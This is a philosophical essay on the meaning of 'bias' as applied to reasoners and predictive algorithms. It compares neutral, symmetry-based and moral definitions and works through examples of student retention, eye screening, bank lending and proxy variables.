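Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, starts from a neutral dictionary sense of "bias" as a bent or tendency. She then describes a problem that every finite reasoner faces, which philosophers call underdetermination. However much evidence we gather, infinitely many hypotheses are consistent with it. People still learn a great deal about the world, so something other than evidence must be narrowing the options, and Antony argues that biases do this. One is our preference for simple explanations. Another is our expectation that the future will resemble the past,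 which, as David Hume argued, we cannot learn from experience because learning from experience depends on it.

Johnson gives an example from vision science. A printed circle that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or just ink on flat paper. The image on the retina is the same in each case. People see a bump because the visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above. In a world lit by the sun, this assumption usually leads people to see the right shape, but here it misleads them because the paper is flat. Johnson suggests that deep-sea creatures whose light mostly came from below would have the opposite assumption and would see a hollow. People can't discover the assumption by introspection, and scientists needed experiments to find it.

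Johnson draws on such cases to define biases in general as assumptions that don't come from the evidence and that systematically reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number. By this definition, any generalization beyond what someone has observed involves bias.

### Three students and a fourth

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that machines are in the same position, because a learning algorithm can't generalize to new cases without an inductive bias, a built-in restriction or preference. For example, suppose a university has records of only three students, A, B and C, and wants to predict whether student D will stay.

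| Student | Strong school grades | Financial aid | Lives on campus | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stayed |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Stayed |
| C | No | Yes | No | Left |
| D | Yes | No | No | ? |

Each of the following rules fits all three records.

| Rule | Prediction for D |
| --- | --- |
| Students with strong grades stay and the rest leave | Stays |
| Students who live on campus stay and the rest leave | Leaves |
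| Students leave only if they get aid and live off campus | Stays |
| Students stay only if they have strong grades and live on campus | Leaves |

Three yes-or-no facts allow for 8 kinds of student. A rule assigns one of two outcomes to each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The three records fix the outcomes for three kinds, which leaves 2⁵, or 32, rules that fit perfectly. Of these, 16 predict that D will stay and 16 predict that D will leave. The same tie occurs for every kind of student missing from the records, and adding records of other kinds wouldn't break it. Even if the university had records of seven kinds, two rules would still fit, and they would disagree about the eighth.

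So an algorithm that gives every rule equal weight can only repeat what is already in its records. To predict anything about D, it needs a preference that the records don't provide. Suppose it considers only rules that use a single fact. Of these, only the first two in the table fit the records, and they still give different predictions for D. If the algorithm also favors the rule that uses grades over the one that uses housing, it predicts that D will stay. Students who live off campus have a stake in that preference, although its designer may have chosen it for purely technical reasons.

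The argument proves that every algorithm that generalizes has some inductive bias, but designers can choose which one, so it doesn't follow that an algorithm must be biased against women or any other group. Someone who defends a hiring program by saying that all learning requires bias is answering a complaint about bias against a group with a fact about inductive bias.

### How a neutral tendency becomes a prejudice

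Johnson argues that social prejudice, like the visual system's assumption about light, leads from limited information to a definite conclusion, in this case about a person. Johnson imagines three mathematics programs that reject an applicant named Mary. At the first, the evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. At the second, the evaluator sincerely believes in equality but feels, for reasons she can't state, that Mary is less suitable. The third uses software trained on the records of past students who had successful careers, most of them men. Johnson counts all three as the same bias because in each case the input is that Mary is a woman and the output is that she is unsuitable, even though the steps in between differ.

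If bias were always a belief, only the first evaluator would clearly be biased. Johnson compares the less obvious kind of bias to a chess player's habit of bringing the queen out early. The player chooses each move deliberately and is surprised when an opponent complains about the habit, which exists only in the pattern of moves. Similarly, a program might treat women as unsuitable even though it contains no rule about them.

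If bias is neutral in itself, Antony and Johnson need to explain what makes some biases bad. Antony calls a version of this problem the "bias paradox". Feminist philosophers argued that nobody can be fully impartial, and that making impartiality an ideal was a mistake. But they also wanted to criticize male philosophers for being partial to men, and it is not obvious on what grounds they could do so.

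Antony answers that good and bad biases can come from the same mental habits and differ in the environment where people use them. One habit is to assume that members of a group share a hidden nature. Psychologists found that children told that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" are more likely to expect the same of others they meet in that context than children told that she eats carrots whenever she can. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. That generalization is useful to hikers. But when people apply the same habit to an unfamiliar religious group after a few of its members commit a violent crime, the result is prejudice.

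This can't be the whole explanation, because Antony has to appeal to a norm of justice to say that injustice has distorted an environment. Her account therefore still needs norms, but for judging a bias rather than identifying one. She also treats wishful thinking separately. A tobacco company that pays for research on smoking wants a particular answer, and unlike our preference for simple explanations, this desire doesn't help anyone find the truth. Antony therefore keeps objectivity as an ideal, by which she means having no stake in the result.

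### Mistakes that are systematic but don't look like biases

Some systematic departures from a norm don't seem to be biases. Johnson's example is a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of people who regularly make the same logical error, such as concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain makes the street wet.

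Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, a term he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer, more theoretically useful one, which may differ slightly from ordinary usage at the edges. The reviewer doesn't accept this, because logical errors are common and calling them biases is more than a small change. Symmetry gives Kelly a better answer. As Waters and Honenberger read him, breaking a norm counts as bias to the extent that the norm requires some symmetry. The norm for pronouncing "Gödel" doesn't require treating two things alike, so mispronouncing the name is a mistake but not a bias.

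The reviewer's most interesting counterexample is another basketball referee. When a defender steps sideways into the path of a player who has the ball, the defender has committed a foul, but this referee always calls the foul against the player with the ball. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams. The reviewer thinks the referee is incompetent but not biased, whereas Kelly's account implies bias. But a player who often drives towards the basket could reasonably say that this referee is biased in favor of defenders. Whether the mistakes amount to bias depends on whether we compare the two teams or compare attackers with defenders, so the example does little to weaken Kelly's account.

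Another objection concerns misleading evidence. People once believed that the sun goes around the earth, and their evidence supported it. Kelly seems committed to calling them biased, because they departed from a norm of truth or accuracy. The reviewer thinks they obviously weren't biased, and suggests that Kelly has misidentified the norm. According to internalists about justification, truth is the goal of belief, but the norm is to fit one's beliefs to one's evidence. Kelly could drop accuracy from his list of genuine norms and keep the rest of his account. But the woman with the one-sided news source would then be mistaken without being biased, and he could no longer use cases like hers to argue that rationality requires bias.

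The internalist view is more plausible for people than for algorithms. We may excuse a person who reasons well from bad evidence. But a university that buys a model to find students at risk wants to know who will actually drop out, and has little reason to care that the model accurately fits a misleading record.

### Whether "bias" has a neutral sense

A biased coin and the visual system's assumption about light both look like cases of bias in which nobody has broken a genuine norm. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, so he can reply that these are biases only in the non-pejorative sense and don't count against his account of the pejorative one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction can't protect Kelly's account from these cases, and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all.

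Berker makes the same complaint about Kelly's reply to skeptics, who say that we can't know that the external world is real. Kelly admits that we are biased against the skeptic's hypotheses but maintains that we can still know they are false. That admission is harmless only if the bias is of the innocuous kind.

In *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are and resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Ordinary practice supports him on this point. Statisticians call half the sample mean a biased estimator, and they aren't criticizing it or misusing a word. Berker could reply that their "bias" is a separate technical term with the same spelling, which would fit the engineers' use of "bias" for a number inside a neural network, but the statistical and everyday uses are closer than that. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms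 too high is biased in the statistician's sense, and its owner would call it biased without having studied statistics.

### Whether the two accounts describe the same thing

Johnson thinks the accounts complement each other. Buridan's ass faces a choice between equally good bales of hay. The choice is symmetric, and it is also underdetermined, since nothing about the bales determines which one to choose. If the ass systematically goes left, it both breaks the symmetry and resolves the underdetermination. Antony and Johnson's account would then describe what all biases have in common, and Kelly's would pick out the bad ones.

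Kelly replied that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. The threatened referee seems to be such a case, because he can see that nobody committed a foul, so his evidence settles the question. The same is true of an evaluator who knows that Mary is the best applicant and rejects her out of spite. A bent coin poses a different problem for the functional account, because it doesn't draw conclusions from evidence.

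These cases show that the functional account doesn't cover everything people call bias. Johnson could answer that it isn't meant to, since it too is an explication. The account works best for systems that make inferences, including predictive algorithms. But an algorithm can be biased in ways that have little to do with inference. If a company has its program subtract ten points from every woman's score after the model produces it, the program is plainly biased against women, even though the subtraction resolves no uncertainty about anybody.

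### Sorting the asymmetries of AI systems

Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's idea of symmetry to AI but drop the requirement that bias violate a genuine norm. They define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. Such asymmetries can appear in how people collect data, how much they collect about each group, what the data contain, how an algorithm handles the data, how accurate the model is about different groups, and what the final decisions are. A system can have one of these asymmetries without the others.

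Many biases are harmless or necessary. The world is not symmetrical, so a model with no asymmetries would describe it badly. Waters and Honenberger propose that unacceptable biases are unacceptable for at least one of three reasons.

| Type of bias | What goes wrong | When it may be acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error bias | The system misrepresents something it ought to represent accurately | Some inaccuracy is unavoidable and the system's benefits outweigh it |
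| Unfair inequality bias | The system distributes something unfairly between people or groups | Even the worst-off people benefit and no less unfair system is feasible |
| Process bias | The system departs from a valid ideal of procedure, such as the rules of probability | The departure makes the system more accurate overall |

One bias can belong to several types. Waters and Honenberger imagine a charity that has promised to rank requests for emergency food by need and then by distance from its warehouses. A review finds that requests from certain places went to the bottom of the list, however great the need. The charity broke its own procedure and may also have treated people in those places unfairly. In another example, a model of consumer behavior is trained on data that represent women badly. The model is inaccurate about women, which is an error bias, and it serves them less well than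 men, which is an unfair inequality.

The classification is useful because the types require different evidence. An analyst can look for an error bias by comparing the model with the facts. Finding an unfair inequality also requires a view about fairness.

The definition is less of an improvement on Danks and London's than Waters and Honenberger suggest. Their example of the athlete who fails to make the team causes trouble for them too, because a coach who picks the fastest runners treats fast and slow runners asymmetrically. They can deny that this is bias by saying that the context doesn't call for that symmetry, but then what counts as bias depends mostly on what counts as "relevant". It also isn't always obvious where the asymmetry lies. A scale that adds two kilograms to everybody's weight treats all its users alike, but it counts as biased because its errors all fall on the same side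 of the true weight.

### What "an unbiased algorithm" would mean

For Danks and London, the phrase "unbiased algorithm" is incomplete until somebody names a standard. On Kelly's account it is complete without one, and would mean an algorithm that doesn't systematically depart from any genuine norm that applies to it. People who accept different norms will apply this very demanding description to different algorithms, but on Kelly's account at most one side of such a dispute is right. If the genuine norms conflict over a certain kind of decision, no algorithm that makes the decision can fit the description.

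On Antony and Johnson's account, an unbiased learning algorithm could never make a prediction about student D, so nobody would want to buy it. A customer who asks for an unbiased algorithm must want something else, presumably an algorithm without bad biases, and would have to explain which biases are bad.

Waters and Honenberger would ask anyone who calls an algorithm biased which symmetry it violates, since an algorithm that preserved every symmetry would have to give everybody the same prediction. They recommend that the person also explain whether the asymmetry is undesirable, and why. People who call an algorithm "biased" in anger usually think this is too obvious to need explaining.

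## The view that a charge of bias is a moral charge

Some writers make the accusing sense of "biased" part of its definition, so that an algorithm is biased only if it wrongs somebody. For them, "unfairly biased" is as redundant as "illegally smuggled", and a harmless departure from a standard isn't a bias.

### Unfairness as part of the definition

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early moral definition of bias in 1996. They defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" to the advantage of others (quoted in Simon, Wong and Rieder, *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, 2020). A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

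*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) draws two consequences from the definition. First, unfair treatment isn't bias unless it is systematic, which Fazelpour and Danks would accept. Second, systematic error isn't bias unless the outcome is unfair, which is where the definition differs from the neutral one. The faulty bathroom scale, the halved sample mean and the weapon's safety module produce no unfair outcomes, so none of them is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

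A system can be biased without anyone intending the unfairness. Friedman and colleagues describe voting machines that displayed the ballot above the eye level of short voters, many of them elderly women, which made it harder for them to read. Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, as when designers unknowingly make software that suits boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from design problems, such as punch-card voting systems so confusing that people with little education often spoiled their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use. For example, American educational games that reward competition can disadvantage students whose culture values cooperation.

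According to Simon and colleagues, Friedman and Nissenbaum called biased systems "instruments of injustice" and wanted every system to be judged partly on whether it is free from bias. That demand makes sense only if "bias" means something unfair. Moral definitions of bias are still common. *Bias by Design?* (2025) collects definitions of bias in AI, some specific to healthcare, and concludes that they imply a judgment that the outcomes are undesirable, unjust or harmful.

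The definition doesn't specify which grounds are inappropriate. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) imagine a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority than for the majority. The gap disappears when analysts compare only applicants with similar income, assets, education and credit history. Suppose the algorithm approves 80% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances, whatever their ethnicity. If 70% of majority applicants but only 30% of minority applicants have strong finances, the algorithm will approve 65% of majority applicants and 45% of minority applicants.

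Minority applicants in this example have weaker finances because of discrimination in education, housing and work, and as a result they are less likely to repay. The bank's refusals widen the wealth gap. The bank will say that credit history is a reasonable ground for refusal because it predicts repayment, while a critic will say that using it passes an old injustice on to the next generation.

### From a description to a demand

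Muralidharan and colleagues start with a purely descriptive sense of "bias", in which an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. This is narrower than Danks and London's definition, but just as morally neutral. Concluding that a company must fix an algorithm because it is less accurate for women requires the further premise that the difference is objectionable.

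Muralidharan and colleagues next define a moral sense of bias. An algorithm is biased in this sense if its accuracy differs between groups, using it on everyone alike would be pro tanto wrong, and the difference in accuracy is what makes it wrong. "Pro tanto" means that at least one thing is wrong with using it, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues think people use "biased" in this sense when they evaluate algorithms morally. It would be odd to call an algorithm objectionably biased but say that nobody has a duty to do anything about it. So a person who calls it biased is also telling somebody to repair it, compensate its victims or restrict its use.

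They apply their argument only to "attributions" of bias, their term for attempts to impose a view on other people. These include laws, official guidelines, ethics committee rulings and protests. A discussion in a philosophy class doesn't count, and neither does a chief executive's decision that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release. But an activist who corners her in a restaurant to harangue her about the algorithm is attributing bias to it.

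### Demands that nobody could reasonably reject

The next premise comes from political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the basic principle as a test for laws, under which a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. John Rawls applied this idea to constitutions and basic questions of justice. Gerald Gaus and others extended it to moral demands, even those not backed by force. Muralidharan and colleagues adopt a version of this extension. They argue that in public settings we may demand that people do something only if no one could reasonably disagree that they ought to do it. On this view, we may not demand that strangers keep the Sabbath, because someone could reasonably disagree that they ought to.

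Their reason is that only some disagreements come from bad reasoning or missing evidence. If the executive rejects a demand because she has made a mistake, the activist is only reminding her of reasons that already apply to her. But if she could reason flawlessly and still disagree, complying would mean following the activist's will rather than the moral truth. Muralidharan and colleagues call such demands authoritarian. On Kelly's account, an accuser who appeals to a genuine norm can be right about a bias even if others disagree. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that this can happen but think being right is not enough to justify a public demand.

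Muralidharan and colleagues set a high bar for reasonable disagreement. Both people must be rational and adequately motivated by morality, their evidence must be equally good, and they must still disagree if both reason flawlessly. By this standard, they think, nobody who accepts laws against drunk driving could reasonably reject a vaccine mandate during a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. A footnote in the manuscript of *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* compares a death rate of about 1% among Americans who caught COVID with about 0.06 deaths per 100 drunk drivers. These figures measure different things, because the first is an infected person's own risk of dying and the second includes people whom drunk drivers killed. A careful reader could reject the comparison, which suggests how hard it is to show that no reasonable person disagrees.

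If any reasonable dissenter can block a demand, then the least demanding reasonable moral theory always determines what can be demanded. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that many readers will find this implausible.

### Two versions of an eye-screening algorithm

Common definitions of algorithmic bias mention inequities, unfair outcomes or harm to protected groups. Muralidharan and colleagues think that these definitions presuppose egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself, and that people can reasonably reject this view. One reason to reject it is the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, a hospital that made its test as bad for one group as it already was for another would have done something good in one respect, even though it helped nobody.

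Their main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Trained human graders detect 90% of screened patients who need to see a specialist. An algorithm detects 97% of them in one ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. Detection improves for both groups, but there is now a gap between them. In a variant of the case, the algorithm detects 89% in group M and still 100% elsewhere.

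| View of justice | 97% in group M, 100% elsewhere | 89% in group M, 100% elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong egalitarian: inequality is always wrong | Wrong to use | Wrong to use |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality always counts against an action but can be outweighed | One thing is wrong with it, though the benefits may justify using it | At least one thing is wrong with it |
| Prioritarian: benefits to the worst off matter most | The gap may be justified, because group M gains too | Wrong, because group M does worse than with human graders |
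| Sufficientarian: below some threshold, people's well-being matters more | Nothing wrong, because 97% is plausibly enough | Wrong, because group M gets less than the standard of care |
| Libertarian: only force, coercion, theft or deception makes a distribution unjust | Nothing wrong | Wrong, because patients expect the standard of care and the doctor deceives them |

In the first version, reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong, so Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that nobody may publicly call the algorithm biased. In the second version, using it on everyone would be wrong on all these views.

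Utilitarians, who care only about the total amount of well-being, would also object to the second version, because using the algorithm on everyone is better than not using it but isn't the best option. Suppose each group has 100 patients who need a specialist. Human graders would find 180 of the 200, the algorithm would find 189, and a clinic that used human graders for group M and the algorithm for everyone else would find 190.

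The libertarian's agreement is the least secure, because a clinic that posted a notice saying its software finds only 89% of cases in group M would no longer be deceiving anyone. Muralidharan and colleagues have a better argument, which is that every plausible moral view gives doctors some duty to promote each patient's interests. But that duty comes from the doctor's role, and a bank has no comparable duty to loan applicants.

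### Adding to an injustice without doing wrong

Many definitions also count an algorithm as biased if it adds to structural injustice, which results from how a society's institutions and practices work together. Muralidharan and colleagues deny that adding to such injustice is always wrong. They give the example of Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudices about race, sexuality and looks. Each ticket she sells makes an unjust distribution of wealth slightly more unequal. Someone might want to tax her heavily because of this and still think she does nothing wrong by selling tickets. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly argued that a single mother can become homeless through a series of market transactions, none of which is wrong in itself.

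They then add some history to the first eye-screening case. Members of group M face discrimination at work, so many have insecure jobs and can't afford time off for a screening. Group M makes up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients graders refer to specialists. With the algorithm, that share falls to 7.1%.

A group can gain referrals and still fall further behind. Of every 1,000 patients whom the graders refer, 73 belong to group M and 927 don't. The algorithm raises the number from group M to about 79 and the number of other patients to 1,030, so group M gets about six more referrals while everyone else gets 103 more.

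Muralidharan and colleagues argue that fixing workplace discrimination isn't obviously the job of a diagnostic tool, or even of a hospital. A critic could answer that a health service has a duty to reach patients who don't come to screenings. Muralidharan and colleagues don't need to refute this critic, because their requirement rules out the public charge of bias as long as the opposite view is also reasonable.

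### The final definition and the bank

They conclude that an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Using it violates distributive justice according to the most permissive of the reasonable standards.
- No one can reasonably disagree that the violation came about in a way that involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

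They suggest that the most permissive reasonable standard is a libertarian or classical liberal one. (Classical liberals accept some social safety net.)

They use the bank only to raise the question of what bias is, but their definition also applies to it. If the algorithm predicts repayment equally well for both groups, it fails the definition's first condition and is therefore not biased, however much it widens the wealth gap.

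Even if the algorithm were less accurate for the minority, theorists of justice would disagree. Egalitarians would object to the wider gap. Prioritarians would want to know whether the rejected applicants would be better off with loans, since some would default, and sufficientarians would ask whether the refusals leave anyone without enough. Libertarians would generally let the bank choose its customers, but might object if the majority's wealth came from past force. Muralidharan and colleagues give slavery and legally enforced restrictions on Black Americans as examples. The bank could reply that repairing this history is the government's responsibility, and if that reply is reasonable, the third condition is not met.

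The first condition also seems to exclude some plain cases of discrimination. Suppose a model predicts repayment equally well for Black and white applicants, but the bank's software requires a score of 0.9 from Black applicants and 0.7 from white ones. Muralidharan and colleagues say that a loan algorithm is clearly biased if it rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk, yet here the predictions are equally accurate. They could answer that the relevant output is the loan decision, and count each refusal of a creditworthy applicant as inaccurate. They would then have to explain how a decision can be accurate or inaccurate in the same sense as a prediction.

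### Whether any algorithm would still be biased

Some reasonable libertarian may always object, in which case no charge of bias would ever pass. The eye-screening variant is one answer to this worry. Discrimination in lending and hiring is a harder test, because an employer can reject Black applicants without using force or fraud.

Muralidharan and colleagues reply that libertarianism is a theory about when force is permissible, and that a libertarian can think discrimination is wrong without wanting the state to punish it. Such a libertarian would favor social pressure, and a public charge of bias is one form of it. This reply works better for protests than for laws, because a legislator who bans biased hiring software intends to use the state's power, which this libertarian rejects. Muralidharan and colleagues respond that libertarians must explain why theft justifies state interference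 and discrimination doesn't, and that without a plausible explanation the libertarian view isn't reasonable.

Other libertarians think discrimination isn't wrong at all. Muralidharan and colleagues call this view unreasonable, partly because of its implications and partly because its defenders would have to show that discrimination involves no disrespect or harm, or that disrespect and harm aren't even pro tanto wrong. But egalitarians can argue against more permissive theories in the same way. They can say that a theory has unacceptable implications if it implies that nothing is wrong in the bank case, and they can offer their own arguments about harm. Muralidharan and colleagues concede that if someone showed the permissive theories to be unreasonable, their definition would become more egalitarian.

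So a lot depends on what people would believe if they reasoned flawlessly, which nobody can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists expect ideally rational people to agree where ordinary people don't. If such people would agree about justice, the requirement blocks only mistaken charges of bias, but if they would disagree about nearly everything, it blocks nearly all charges. Muralidharan and colleagues need flawless reasoners to agree that discrimination is wrong but still disagree about equality. That may be correct, but they haven't shown it.

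### Whether the requirement favors the status quo

Whether the eye-screening algorithm is biased depends on how good the existing service is. It is biased at 89% because human graders reach 90%. In a country where graders find only 80%, the same algorithm would improve care for group M, and the theories would no longer agree. Patients who already receive poor care would then have weaker grounds for alleging bias than patients who receive good care.

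The requirement also places the burden of proof on the critic. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) uses the same tradition in political philosophy to place it on the people who deploy algorithms. He thinks they must justify the outputs to those affected. The two positions are compatible, but their emphasis is very different. When a court uses a risk score to decide whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial, the detention is coercion, so on the basic principle the court needs a justification that every member of the public has reason to accept. If a defendant could reasonably reject the score, the court lacks that justification. A private bank can more easily claim that it is only declining to lend, and in that case the requirement mostly protects the bank.

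Rawls's own version of the principle of public reason was much narrower. Holm (2025), in *Policing the borders of bioethics*, argues that its scope and application have changed since bioethicists took it over from political philosophy. Muralidharan and colleagues use the principle so broadly that it excludes much more than egalitarian charges of bias. *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism* applies it to religious restrictions in bioethics and concludes that any view stricter than the most permissive one, religious or not, must stay out of public demands.

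The public justification requirement may even fail to meet its own standard. Some philosophers reject it after careful thought, and if their disagreement is reasonable, nobody may publicly demand that activists and ethics committees follow it. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt scholarly exploration, so they can publish their argument without breaking their own rule. But an ethics committee that adopted their definition as binding policy would be making a public demand, which the exemption doesn't cover.

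### Whether "objectionably biased" would be enough

Someone who prefers the neutral definition could keep it and say "objectionably biased" when making an accusation. Muralidharan and colleagues give three reasons against this. The neutral definition doesn't match how people use "bias" in moral discussions, listeners would confuse the neutral sense with the accusing one, and a successful effort to make the word neutral might weaken the social norm against discrimination.

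The first reason counts at least as strongly against their own definition. Many people would call the bank's algorithm biased because it adds to an unjust gap, and Muralidharan and colleagues want them to stop saying so in public. Usage also isn't uniform, as *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) notes. The risk of confusion is real, but their proposal creates a similar risk. It lets their chief executive use the ordinary moral sense when she calls her algorithm too biased to release, but holds an activist who says the same thing outside her office to a stricter test.

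Their argument also infers what is true from what people are entitled to say. A doctor may have no right to tell a patient's employer about an illness, but the patient is still ill. Similarly, even if activists aren't entitled to accuse the bank publicly, its algorithm may still be biased. Muralidharan and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that an algorithm can be biased in the ordinary moral sense even when nobody is entitled to call it biased. Their stricter definition is best read as a rule for public accusations.

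That reading is compatible with the neutral definition. An analyst can report that an eye-screening algorithm finds 97% of cases in one group and 100% in another, and call this a bias relative to the standard of equal detection, without demanding anything. If she adds that the bias is objectionable and that the hospital must correct it, she is making a moral demand. Using the neutral definition doesn't exempt her from whatever rules apply to such demands, but it lets the hospital accept her figures while disputing her conclusion.

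## Whether an algorithm can be accurate and also ignore forbidden information

Danks and London argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that it is sometimes impossible to build an algorithm that predicts accurately and never uses race or sex, and that developers then face a "forced choice" between two types of bias.

The argument has six steps:

1. A sensitive attribute, such as sex, carries information about the outcome that the algorithm's other inputs don't.
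2. A moral or legal norm forbids the algorithm to use that attribute.
3. An algorithm that uses the attribute breaches the norm, so it is morally or legally biased.
4. An algorithm that omits the attribute makes systematic errors, so it is statistically biased.
5. Every algorithm either uses the attribute or omits it.
6. Therefore no algorithm is free of both biases.

Danks and London conclude that in these cases it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means. The word suggests a goal that developers should work towards, but nobody can reach it in these cases.

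### Why omitting the attribute causes errors

Suppose a university uses an entrance test to predict the final grades of two groups of students, the Greens and the Blues. Of the students who scored 50 on the test, half are Greens, who go on to average 70, and half are Blues, who average 60. A blind model, which doesn't receive the student's group, has to make the same prediction for all of them. Its best prediction is 65, which is on average 5 points too low for the Greens and 5 too high for the Blues.

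To put this generally, let X be the permitted features, A the sensitive attribute and Y the outcome. E[Y | X] is the average outcome among everyone with features X, and E[Y | X, A = a] is the average among those of them who belong to group a. The best blind prediction is E[Y | X], so its average error for group a is

error for group a = E[Y | X] − E[Y | X, A = a]

A positive error means that the model overestimates the group. The blind prediction is itself an average of the group averages, weighted by each group's share of the people with those features:

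E[Y | X] = Σ P(A = a | X) × E[Y | X, A = a]

The errors, weighted in the same way, therefore add up to zero. If the model overestimates one group, it must underestimate another. More records won't remove these errors, because they only make the estimate of 65 more precise.

The size of each group's error depends on the groups' relative sizes. If Greens were 90% of the students who scored 50, the blind model would predict 69, which is 1 point too low for the Greens and 9 points too high for the Blues. The two errors still differ by 10 points, but the smaller group now has the larger error.

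(These are errors at a single test score. A blind model could underestimate the Greens who scored 50, overestimate the Greens who scored 80, and still be right about Greens on average.)

### What the argument assumes

The first step is false if the attribute adds no predictive information once the other features are known. If Greens and Blues with the same test score get the same grades on average, both errors are zero and the blind model loses no accuracy. This can be true even if Greens get much better grades overall, as long as their test scores are correspondingly higher. So a difference in outcomes between two groups doesn't show that developers must choose between accuracy and ignoring the attribute. To find out, they have to compare the outcomes of people from the two groups who have the same permitted features.

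The fourth step depends on which statistical standard we use. A prediction of 65 is exactly right on average for all students who scored 50, but wrong for the Greens and the Blues considered separately. Someone defending the blind model could say that it is statistically unbiased and that the critic has switched to a more demanding standard. By the critic's reasoning, almost every model is biased, because there is always some informative variable it doesn't use. For example, if eldest children get slightly better grades than their siblings, a model that ignores birth order is wrong about both groups.

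The critic can reply that errors about races and sexes matter more than errors about eldest children. This is a good reply, but it relies on a moral judgment about which groups matter. Danks and London's conflict arises for anyone who wants an algorithm to be right about each group and also to ignore group membership, but not for someone who only wants it to be right on average for people with the same permitted features.

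The fifth step assumes we know what it means to "use" an attribute. A model that never receives a student's group might still make predictions that depend heavily on it.

### Proxies

Johnson, in an article also titled *Algorithmic Bias*, imagines a program that predicts who is bad with computers. Its designer leaves out age but includes how much each person trusts Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. The program can then classify old people much as it would if it had their ages. Similarly, US zip codes often indicate race because many neighborhoods are racially homogeneous. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a learning algorithm gives weight to whatever predicts the outcome, and if the sensitive attribute is unavailable, the next best predictor is often something correlated with it.

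Suppose the university also records which district each student lives in. Of the students who scored 50, 80% of the Greens live in the North and 20% in the South, and for the Blues it is the other way round. The district makes no difference to anyone's grades, so Greens average 70 and Blues 60 wherever they live. A model that receives the district but not the group will predict:

North: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68

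South: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62

The six-point difference comes entirely from the students' groups. The predictions are least accurate for Greens in the South and Blues in the North, where they are now off by 8 points. But the average prediction is 66.8 for Greens and 63.2 for Blues, so each group's average error has fallen from 5 points to 3.2.

A blind model can become accurate about every group in two ways. Its features might explain why the groups differ, in which case adding the attribute would not improve its predictions, or they might reveal which group each person belongs to. If every Green lived in the North and every Blue in the South, the blind model would predict 70 for Greens and 60 for Blues, and its average error for each group would be zero. It would also treat the two groups exactly as a model that used the attribute would.

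The university could delete the district too, but deleting every proxy can be costly. Johnson describes a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publications instead. Women write roughly 14% to 16% of published philosophy papers, although they are about a quarter of philosophy faculty, so a publication record is a proxy for sex. It is also a reasonable thing for a hiring committee to look at. Johnson concludes that the more proxies we remove, the less accurate our decisions are likely to be. (Johnson adds that our standards of accuracy may themselves reflect past injustice. For example, a committee might define a good candidate as one who resembles the people it promoted before.)

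*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests starting by removing variables that can be dropped without reducing accuracy. If a hiring model is just as accurate without a variable that is correlated with sex, the employer can drop that variable and discriminate less. This works if the variable was useless, but accuracy can also stay the same because another variable carries the same information. For example, if a model receives both first names and schools, and many applicants went to single-sex schools, dropping the names may reduce accuracy only slightly because the schools still reveal many applicants' sex. The article also warns that a model that relies less on proxies for sex may rely more on proxies for race.

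### Fitting with the attribute and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep variables such as zip codes and credit scores while removing their proxy effects. The analyst first fits a model that includes the forbidden attribute, so that the model doesn't credit the zip code with differences that are really due to race. Then the analyst makes predictions as if everyone had the same average value of the attribute. For a linear model, the two stages are:

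fit: Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂A

predict: b₀ + b₁X + b₂Ā

Here Ā is the average of A in the population. At the university, let A be 1 for Greens and 0 for Blues. In the fitted model, being Green adds 10 points and the district adds nothing. With Ā equal to 0.5, the model predicts 60 + 10 × 0.5 = 65 for every student who scored 50, whichever district they live in.

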